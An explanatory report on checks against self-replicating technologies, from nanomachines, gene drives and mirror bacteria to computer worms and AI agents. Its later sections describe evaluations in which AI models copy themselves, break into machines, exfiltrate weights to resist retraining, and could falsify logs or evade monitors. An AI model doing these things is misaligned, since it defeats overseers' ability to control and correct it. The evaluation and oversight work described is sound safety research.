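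Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, proposed the simplest of these checks in 1992. In his "broadcast architecture", the machine carries no stored instructions equivalent to von Neumann's tape or a cell's DNA. A large external computer works out each step and transmits it, perhaps as pressure waves through the surrounding liquid, and each machine carries out simple orders such as moving its arm by a nanometre. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the design inherently safe because a machine that drifts out of range of the signal can do nothing by itself. They also argue for it on engineering grounds, since a machine without its own computer and memory is smaller and easier to build.

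A designer can also make a machine depend on a component or fuel that nature does not provide, an approach called the "vitamin architecture". Freitas and Merkle describe a surface on which robotic arms assemble more arms, doubling their number each time. The arms need factory-made parts, outside power and a computer's signals, so the growth stops as soon as somebody cuts off any of these.

The Foresight Institute included both ideas in guidelines it drafted at a workshop in February 1999 and revised in 2000. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, developers should also make replicating systems traceable and have them produce audit trails. To guard against the heritable mutations that von Neumann's tape allowed, designers should encrypt any blueprint a machine carries so that a single copying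 error scrambles all of it. A mutant would then almost certainly fail to work, which would prevent the machines from evolving by natural selection.

These rules require a lot of disclosure, but the institute did not settle who would receive it, and an audit trail is useful only if somebody reads it. The drafters suggested that later versions might rely on laboratory certificates, random inspections and insurers, who could offer discounts to developers that complied. They did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. That is a fair objection to bans, but it applies equally to their own design rules, because one developer who leaves out the safeguards is enough to defeat them.

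Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, looked for a check that would work even against such a developer. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he calculated how quickly runaway machines could consume the biosphere. He assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the world, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places.

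Waste heat is much harder to get around. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of such machines would give off about 100 megajoules. At that rate, machines working at full speed would soon burn or boil the living matter they fed on. He estimated that the whole process would take about 20 months if the machines warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. However, his formula gives 20 months for the last doubling alone, and by his own rule the heat-limited stage lasts about twice as long, or more than three years. Heat would also show up early. In one of his examples, the machines reach the temperature limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter, with about seven months still to go.

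Unusually, this check needs no disclosure from whoever built the machines, but it does depend on the machines being inefficient. If they gave off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 14 hours at the same 4°C of warming, though Freitas knew of no design that came close. Machines that consumed only tyre rubber and road asphalt could do a lot of damage without heating the planet, and for those he recommended regular monitoring and decontamination. Defenders also need a way to respond once they detect the machines. Freitas expected them to have molecular machines of their own, a plan that the computer scientist Bill Joy criticised. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares such a defence to an immune system and concedes that skilled attackers could turn it against itself.

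By 2004 Drexler himself was playing down the danger of accidents. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful molecular manufacturing does not need a free-living replicator. A factory could use specialised machines fixed in place, each doing one job. Jacobstein adds that a machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. If that is right, a rule against free-living replicators would barely hinder manufacturers, and no honest company would have a reason to break it. The remaining danger is someone who wants a weapon, and Jacobstein thinks a determined group could build one, though with considerable difficulty.

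### Gene drives

A gene drive is different because it is designed to spread through a wild population. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass one to each offspring, so a gene on only one copy reaches about half the offspring. A drive contains the gene-editing system CRISPR, made up of a protein that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that determines where it cuts. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, the drive cuts the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, and this copies the drive too. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

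If copying succeeds a fraction c of the time, an animal with one copy of the drive passes it to (1 + c)/2 of its young, or 95% when c = 0.9. While the drive is rare, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation. A harmless drive that starts in 1% of the population's chromosomes would be in about 95% of them after nine generations. A harmful drive can spread too. If carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring than other animals, the growth factor becomes (1 + c)(1 − s), which stays above 1 until s reaches about 47%. An ordinary gene that harmful would quickly disappear.

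Resistance to a gene drive can arise when a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and leaves behind an altered sequence that the guide no longer recognises. Natural selection may favour that sequence, and some biologists hoped this would make drives safer. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) tested this hope with mathematical models based on laboratory data. In the models, resistance stopped a drive from taking over a large population completely, but even the least effective drives reported by then would probably still be highly invasive. Few animals are needed to start the spread, so a small field trial of such a drive, or an accident, could amount to a full release.

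In 2016 New Zealand announced a plan to eliminate its rats, stoats and possums by 2050, and it has reportedly considered using gene drives to do so. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that self-propagating drives could spread by accident to places where people had not agreed to their use. A drive released against brushtail possums, which are pests in New Zealand, could spread to Australia, where they are native. Scientists have proposed releasing another drive to overwrite a harmful one, but *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave CRISPR in the wild gene pool.

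One answer is a gene drive that eventually stops spreading. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive split into parts at separate places in the genome. In a drive with three parts, A carries the intended change, B causes the cell to copy A, and C causes it to copy B. Nothing copies C, so animals inherit it in the ordinary way.

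In a simple example, 100 animals with one copy of each part are released into a large, stable population in which each animal leaves two young on average. The example assumes that copying always works, that the parts do no harm, and that carriers mate only with wild animals. After ten generations, about 100 animals still carry C, because each carrier leaves on average one young that inherits it. About 1,100 carry B and 5,600 carry A. Under the same assumptions, more than 100,000 animals would carry an ordinary drive. If C harms its carriers even slightly, it gradually disappears. B then loses its means of spreading and dwindles, and later A does the same.

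In theory, people therefore control how far the change spreads by choosing how many animals to release. The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* still classed daisy chains as theoretical. In *Daisy-chain gene drives*, Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note that the parts stay together as designed only when copying works ideally, and they model the effects of resistance and weak cutting. A worse failure would be a DNA rearrangement that placed a part beside the machinery that copies it, because that part would then become a self-propagating drive.

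Other designs spread only if they start out common in the population, so a few stray migrants die out. The disadvantage, according to *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024), is that people must release many animals at the start.

### Publishing plans before experiments

A safer design reduces the risk only from researchers who use it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who worked on both of the studies by Noble's groups, has long argued that gene-drive researchers should also publish their plans before they do the experiments. Scientists normally keep a project private until they have results, which does little harm for most research. But a team that builds a self-propagating drive creates a risk, as soon as the first animals exist, for people outside the laboratory who have had no chance to object. Other scientists might also spot a danger the team has missed,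 and they can help most while the plan is still easy to change.

Some researchers have proposed a public registry of gene-drive projects. An entry might list the species, the type of drive, the containment measures and any planned release site. Neighbouring countries could then learn of a trial in time to respond, and regulators could see how many laboratories were working on the same pest.

The most common objection is that if a small team describes a good idea in public, a larger team may finish the work first, and scientists build careers on being first. A dated entry would prove who had the idea, but hiring committees and journals reward results more than ideas. A laboratory that publishes early takes a risk that its competitors do not, so Esvelt's proposal needs funders or journals to impose the rule on everybody. Since 2005, leading medical journals have applied a similar rule by refusing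 to publish clinical trials that the researchers did not register beforehand.

A short form weakens the objection that registration is a burden, but the burden grows if researchers must update an entry every time an experiment changes. Researchers might also be reluctant to register if activists used the entries to harass staff or block harmless work.

The remaining objection is that a registry could help someone who wanted to do harm. For gene drives the risk seems modest, because they spread over generations, work only in species that reproduce sexually, and can be found by sequencing the animals' DNA. An entry can also name the species and the containment without giving the genetic sequence. For a pathogen that spreads between people in days, the risk of disclosure could easily outweigh the benefit, since even a general description might tell an attacker what to try. Early disclosure is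 therefore a poor rule for biology as a whole. A registry will also never list a project whose backers want it secret, although an outsider who finds an unregistered drive in the wild would at least know that somebody had broken the rule.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Existing life cannot evolve into one because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but chemists might eventually assemble one.

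In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create bacteria from mirror-image molecules, warned against doing so. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so might barely respond to mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. Immune defences normally clear them, but mirror bacteria might go on multiplying. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

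The group argues that mirror bacteria could survive in nature, even though most food there has the wrong handedness for them, because some nutrients have no handedness. *E. coli* grows well on these alone, so a mirror version should too, and engineers could add the ability to eat ordinary sugar. The evidence for the rest of the argument is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the processing that normally triggers an immune response, but nobody has tested a whole mirror cell, and the group does not want anyone to make one to find out.

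Adamala and colleagues also explain why the Asilomar remedies would not be enough. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this. Physical containment sometimes fails even in the most secure laboratories. Even if both worked perfectly, somebody could still engineer the weakness out of a weakened mirror bacterium, which would be far easier than making the first one. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits of mirror bacteria are small compared with these risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

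The group therefore recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards built in, and that funders refuse to support such work. It also wanted to stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. It suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which would make suppliers a source of information about what laboratories were doing. This monitoring would work only until the first mirror cell existed, since a living mirror bacterium would make its own building blocks.

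Critics have questioned whether a prohibition is urgent and how it would affect other research. Adamala and colleagues themselves said a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove hard. Some chemists who work with mirror molecules fear that restrictions would spread to their own research, which could lead to drugs that last longer in the body. Adamala and colleagues say they want no new limits on that research, but the boundary is hard to draw because better tools for making mirror proteins also bring a mirror cell closer. The long lead time makes the danger less pressing, but it also means that few people yet have careers or money invested in the goal, so a prohibition would probably cause fewer losses now than later.

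The warning led to further discussion in 2025. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* reports plans for meetings at several institutions, including the National University of Singapore, to examine the findings and discuss what to do. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its advice does not bind governments.

### Controlled inputs and early disclosure

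One recurring design makes a replicator depend on something that people control, such as the chemical for χ1776, the signal for Merkle's machines or part C of a daisy chain. The dependence lasts only if nature does not supply the input, the replicator cannot evolve a way around it and nobody removes it on purpose. The second condition is hard to meet in bacteria, because they mutate and exist in enormous numbers. Merkle's machines would do better, since a constructor without a blueprint has nothing to mutate. But no technical design can stop a capable person from building a version without the dependence, and the harm that one such version could do differs greatly between cases. It was probably small for most recombinant bacteria, but for mirror bacteria it could be so large that Adamala and colleagues would not accept any version of them.

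The other design is disclosure before the experiment, which deals with people's choices more directly. The NIH reviewers could refuse a plan because they saw it in advance and their agency paid for the work. A public registry would reach more people, but most of them would have no power to stop an experiment. Disclosure also lets outsiders question the technical safeguards while the team can still change them. Someone who reads a plan for a self-propagating gene drive can ask why the team did not choose a daisy chain, and the team can change the design before a drive escapes.

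## Software and AI systems that copy themselves

Self-copying programs have spread across real networks many times, so there are records of what happens both before and after a release. The first worm to attract wide public attention had a limit on its own copying, which its author had deliberately weakened.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to a friend, he wanted to see if it could be done. He originally planned for each copy to check whether a machine already had the worm and, if so, leave it alone. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm install itself about one time in seven even when the answer was yes.

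The worm copied itself onto already infected machines one time in seven, which was far too often. Once every reachable machine is infected, each attempt to spread still adds a seventh of a copy on average. If every copy makes one attempt per round, the number of copies grows by a seventh each round and doubles about every five rounds. The extra copies reached no new machines, but they slowed the infected ones until nobody could use them.

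Most accounts say that the worm hit 6,000 machines. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when people came up with that number, recalls that somebody guessed there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped to fight the worm, surveyed the network and found 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours, and he thought the total was only a couple of thousand. He estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

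Operators of regional networks disconnected them from the main network for several days while they cleaned their machines. This stopped reinfection but also closed a channel for sharing fixes. That same month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a permanent coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University called CERT (from "computer emergency response team"). Administrators could now report anything strange to the centre, which could warn others but could not order anyone to disconnect a machine. A court later sentenced Morris to three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. His was the first felony conviction under the US computer crime law of 1986.

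### Why no scanner can catch every virus

In 1984 the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that nobody can write a program that recognises every virus in advance. Such a program would make reporting centres much less necessary. Suppose a detector could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would spread. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, so the detector would be wrong either way.

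The proof applies only to a detector that must be right about every possible program. A scanner can still recognise all catalogued viruses. It can also catch every virus if its users accept false alarms. For example, a computer that runs only approved programs will block all unapproved viruses, along with a lot of harmless software. People can also still notice a program that is already copying itself across a network. The proof does mean that inspectors cannot have a general test that certifies any piece of software as unable to replicate, but they can restrict what runs on a machine and watch what it does.

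AI models are harder to inspect than ordinary programs because their behaviour depends on the instructions and tools people give them. The same model can draft a letter or install a copy of itself on another computer. Researchers therefore ask a model to copy itself and see how far it gets. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the researchers gave it poor tools.

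### The abilities that AI self-replication needs

An AI system that copies itself without human help needs four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights, which for a closed model means getting them out of the developer's systems;
- obtaining computing power, whether by paying for it or by taking over somebody else's machine;
- running the copy, which means installing the weights and the surrounding software so that the new system works;
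- persisting, which means keeping the copy running when people or faults would otherwise end it.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities. Its 20 families of tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time will meet it if attempts are independent.

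AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that scores rose quickly on a subset of 11 RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at running a copy of themselves and keeping it going.

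A score of 60% on separate tasks is weak evidence of how likely a model is to complete all of them in a row. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and in the real world a model would have to stay undetected throughout. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

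It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Most of the research measures models' ability to replicate rather than their inclination to do so. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which training did produce the behaviour. After training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus sent out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

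### The Fudan study

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, was the first report of an AI system completing the whole task of copying itself. The researchers tested two models whose weights are public, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They told each model to replicate itself on the local device, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, working copy running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. With so few trials, the true rates could plausibly be from 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen.

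Neither model refused to copy itself. In three trials Llama did not figure out how to replicate, and in some of its failures it started a dummy server instead of the model. In another failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict. One system also copied itself before a shutdown, but the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and told the model to copy itself.

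The main criticism is that the models faced no obstacles. The researchers had put the weights and software in the folder where each system started, on a machine with enough spare capacity for a second copy. The models did not need to steal, buy or break into anything, and nobody tried to remove the copies. Of the four abilities, the study tested only running a copy. The task mostly involved copying files, starting programs and fixing errors, although it could take more than 30 steps. "Red line" in the title therefore overstates the result, but the study did show that models well behind the leaders could complete the last technical step. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, and that more capable models did better.

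### Copying after a break-in

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, required agents to break into another computer before installing a working model there, a step the Fudan study did not include. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, because the Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights and installed a copy of a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
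|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% | 27% |

The headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but refusals are also a safeguard, and counting them cuts GPT-5.4's rate by more than half. Opus 4, an older model, took full control of the target machine in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Later models improved mostly by getting better at installing and running the copy, which is ordinary engineering work that AI companies want their models to do well.

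In one run, the smaller Qwen model copied itself through a chain of computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from its results, in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes, far slower than the Slammer worm's 8.5 seconds but faster than most organisations respond. The simulator assumes unlimited targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

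The reproduction number R depends heavily on the supply of targets. In a separate series of chain tests, the larger Qwen model left a working copy at the third machine in about 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. At that rate, each copy would have to attack about 16 suitable machines for R to reach 1. A suitable machine needs powerful chips and a weakness the model can use, and few computers on the internet have both. Palisade's researchers told the agents which machine to attack, so the agents did not have to search for one.

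The machines were also easy targets, each with one simple weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results much less frightening. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new victim would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Both may be right, since a transfer that stands out at a hospital could look normal at an AI company, which is also more likely to have the chips a copy needs.

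### A worm that runs its own language model

Ordinary worms exploit a fixed set of weaknesses, so patching those weaknesses stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), mainly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Cambridge, built a prototype without that limitation. It used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics chip to work out a different attack for each machine. The worm was designed to run the model on infected machines that had such chips, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to a stronger one.

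The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines in 15 seven-day runs. On average, it took control of 23 machines and installed itself on about 20 of them, or 62% of the network. It produced as many as seven generations of copies. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose weaknesses had become public only after the model's training ended, because the researchers let it consult published advisories.

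Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Import AI 467* that a full attack by the worm worked about 37% of the time. If each attempt had that same chance of success, independent of the others, three attempts per machine would infect about 75% of machines. The worm could retry for a week but infected only 62%, so some machines must have been much harder to infect than others.

The setting favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus or intrusion-detection software, and each could reach all the others. The researchers supplied tools for the installation step, which the model handled badly on its own. In the main runs, the copies drew on a shared pool of chips outside the network, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. In a separate test, it did so in about 69% of 32 attempts.

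The number of infected machines initially grew at a steady rate, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The shared pool may have contributed to the steady growth, because extra copies did not add computing power. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the hundreds of model queries required for each target, and expect it to speed up as models and chips improve. For now, defenders would have days to respond, compared with minutes for Slammer. But they could not rely on a single patch, and a later worm might try to hide, which this one did not.

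In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might soon replicate without access to data centres. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Worms have copied themselves for decades, but choosing a new attack for each machine is newer and weakens the defence that worked best against them.

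Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, later treated it only as a checkpoint, and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. The ability to replicate is no longer an automatic barrier to a model's release at either company, so later checks matter more.

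### Who could see a copy, and who could stop it

**Security of weights.** While a model is closed, its developer is best placed to see a copy leave, because the weights have to cross the company's network. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so if a company limited outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to one gigabyte an hour, the transfer would take five days, and staff could stop it at any point. Once the file is outside the network, they can no longer see or delete it.

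A copy made without the model's weights is much easier to control. An agent can install its surrounding software elsewhere and keep sending queries to the developer's servers, but every such copy stops when the developer closes the account. A model could also start unauthorised copies inside the developer's own data centre. The weights would then never cross the boundary that security staff monitor, and nobody outside the company would see anything.

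**Customer checks by cloud providers.** A copy outside the developer's systems needs chips, which it can rent from a cloud provider. A provider that checks its customers' identities knows who opened an account, how they pay and how much computing they use. It can suspend the account and switch off the machine immediately. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

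Cloud providers usually don't look at what their customers are running, and many customers have good reasons to want privacy. A provider hosting a self-copying AI system would probably see only that a customer was running a language model, as thousands of others do. Identity checks also have to work against the systems they are meant to stop, which is why RepliBench includes passing them as a task. A check that someone can complete entirely online gives weaker protection than one that ties the account to a person the provider can find later. Many countries would have to require these checks, since a copy refused by one provider could try another abroad.

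Customer checks don't stop a system from using stolen computing power, because the account on a hacked machine belongs to the victim, who passed the checks honestly. The victim may notice that the chips are unexpectedly busy and can disconnect the machine, but can't shut down copies running elsewhere.

An organisation can keep a list of every agent it runs, with the model, the person responsible, the permissions and the planned end date. If it regularly compares this list with what is running on its chips, operations staff would see any unlisted agent and could stop it. This is the main check on unauthorised copies inside an AI company, since the other checks described here mostly cover activity outside it.

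The records must not depend on the agents' own reports. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm could change its own code, so its logs might have been false. The researchers therefore inspected each machine independently and counted only the infections that both the logs and the inspections confirmed. A company could similarly measure chip use and network traffic with systems that its agents cannot alter. An outside inspector would need access to those measurements as well as the list, because an unauthorised copy would be missing from the list.

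**Shared alerts.** A victim sees only one copy, but a reporting centre like those set up after the Morris worm can connect it with others. The centre can then warn machine owners, cloud providers and the model's developer, each of whom can stop some of the copies. Such warnings could help against a worm that takes five days to infect half a network. But somebody has to notice the first copy, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, which is longer than the whole of Guan's experiment.

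People who receive an alert also need to know what to look for. A single filter worked against the Slammer worm, but an AI worm may attack each machine differently. The AI model's weights are a better sign if the model is closed and the file is unaltered, because any copy outside the developer's systems is almost certainly unauthorised. Finding a public model's weights is weaker evidence, since many thousands of computers hold the same file for legitimate reasons.

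### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so weight security no longer protects anything. The developer cannot close an account, withdraw the model or fix flaws in copies that other people hold. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch off any monitoring that came with it. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at the developer would not have stopped their worm. That leaves cloud providers, machine owners and reporting centres, which have to pick out a harmful copy from a large number of ordinary ones.

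Keeping the leading models closed gives defenders limited time to prepare. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, defenders have less than a year after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability before an open model matches it. They can use that time to patch machines and divide networks into sections so that one infected computer cannot reach all the others.

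Open release lets outsiders examine a model closely and repeat each other's tests, whereas research on a closed model depends on the access its developer allows. Pan and colleagues chose open models partly so they could run them locally and observe the whole process. Hospitals and small companies can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, and defenders can use one to search their own systems for weaknesses. Open release also prevents a few companies from controlling who can use the technology.

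Supporters can add that withholding a new model does not remove the old ones. The model in Guan's worm dates from 2025, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep it. This argument is strong for a model that is no better at replication than those already in circulation, because publishing it adds little danger and has real benefits. The argument is much weaker for the first open model that can get past ordinary defences, because nobody can reverse the release if it turns out to be a mistake.

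A developer can therefore act alone only before it publishes a model, while it can still test the model for replication and decide to hold it back. It would have to test the model with good software built around it. Earlier evaluators had dismissed small open models as too weak to be a serious replication threat, but Guan and colleagues got their results from such a model, mainly by building better software around it. A developer that tests only the model itself could approve one that somebody else turns into a worm a few months later.

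## Measuring how much of AI research is automated

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it can copy itself. Measuring how much of the company's research AI does is harder, because that also depends on which tasks hundreds of employees give to AI and how closely they check the results. A government that wanted companies to disclose this would first have to decide what they should count.

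*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements. Some track the amount of automation, some the speed of AI progress, and others the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work to check and a company that employs fewer researchers has fewer people to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and AI tools can help with the checking. Chan and colleagues want companies to consider several measurements together. For example, greater use of AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

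### Research tasks and productivity

The most familiar measurements are scores on research tasks, such as reproducing the results of a published paper. Companies already publish many of these scores, and outsiders can repeat the tests. The scores also give early warning, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand the task over to it. But the tests have clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks, and most of them test programming. Rising scores therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

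The size of a score can also mislead. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The test is better for comparing models.

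Chan and colleagues also suggest giving the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. Such experiments are expensive, and the result depends on how the teams divide the work. Another option is to track how much less computing power a given score requires each year, which is the efficiency growth used in estimates of r. This measures progress fairly directly but doesn't show whether it came from AI, human researchers or better data. It also doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising. The computing power needed to score 50% could fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%.

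A company can survey its researchers or monitor their work to find out how AI affects their productivity. Surveys are cheap, but researchers who have handed a task over to AI completely may no longer think of it as part of their job and so not mention it. Software could instead record how people divide their time between activities such as writing code and reviewing an agent's code. A large shift towards reviewing would be good evidence of automation. However, employees may object to the monitoring, and the software would miss time spent thinking about a problem on the way home.

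### Computing power and staff

A company that automates its research will probably use more of its computing power to run agents internally, and spend more on computing relative to salaries. Both figures are fairly easy to obtain because companies already track computing power and research spending closely. But both can also change for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $60 million of a $100 million research budget on computing. If the price of computing rises by half and nothing else changes, computing's share of research spending rises to 69%, even though no more of the research is automated.

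Figures for a single model can mislead too. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week, in the training work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss, so the total fell much less than the Astra figure alone would suggest.

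Headcount is hard to interpret. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but for a while it might also want more, because each one can direct a group of agents. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track how performance varies between researchers. If AI makes some people far more productive than others, the gap could appear before headcount falls. But measures of individual performance are unreliable in research, where months without results can precede a breakthrough.

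### Oversight and incidents

The most direct way to check oversight is to take a random sample of AI-produced code, analyses and training logs, and record what review each item received and what defects people found later. A company could then see whether light review lets more mistakes through. But a rise in defects could mean that the agents' work got worse, that reviewers got careless or that testers got better at finding mistakes. Companies would have to agree on what counts as review, since a quick glance and a detailed audit could both be recorded as "human review".

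A list of what agents may do without approval is easier to compile, because companies have to set those permissions anyway. It would show, for instance, whether an agent can start a training run by itself, but not whether the person who approves a run reads the request. To help fill that gap, researchers could complete a short survey after each major decision on whether AI supplied the options, analysed the evidence or made the recommendation that people adopted. They might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

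Chan and colleagues would also count incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. A company can count only the incidents it detects, but it can partly correct for this by instructing a model to misbehave in a controlled test and measuring how often its monitors notice. If they catch 40% of the planted attempts, 20 detected incidents suggest a total of about 50. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to detect as planted ones, but they may be harder to detect if a model is trying to hide them.

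Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how ambiguous such counts are. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocks among more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely attempted anything harmful or that the monitor was too lenient, and many of the blocked actions might have been harmless mistakes.

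### What companies neglect, and who could collect it

Chan and colleagues recommend starting with measurements that are relatively neglected. They divide the work like this:

| Neglected question | Who could collect the data | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up safety research as much as other research? | Companies | Scores on research tasks and staff surveys; controlled comparisons take more effort |
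| How does automation affect oversight? | Companies | AI's role in major decisions, researchers' time and permission lists; incidents and later defects take more effort |
| How much of the work does AI actually do? | Companies, with outside estimates of staff numbers and computing use | Headcount, uses of computing power and its share of spending |
| What is happening across the industry? | Governments, through confidential reports | AI's role in major decisions, incidents, uses of computing power and its share of spending |

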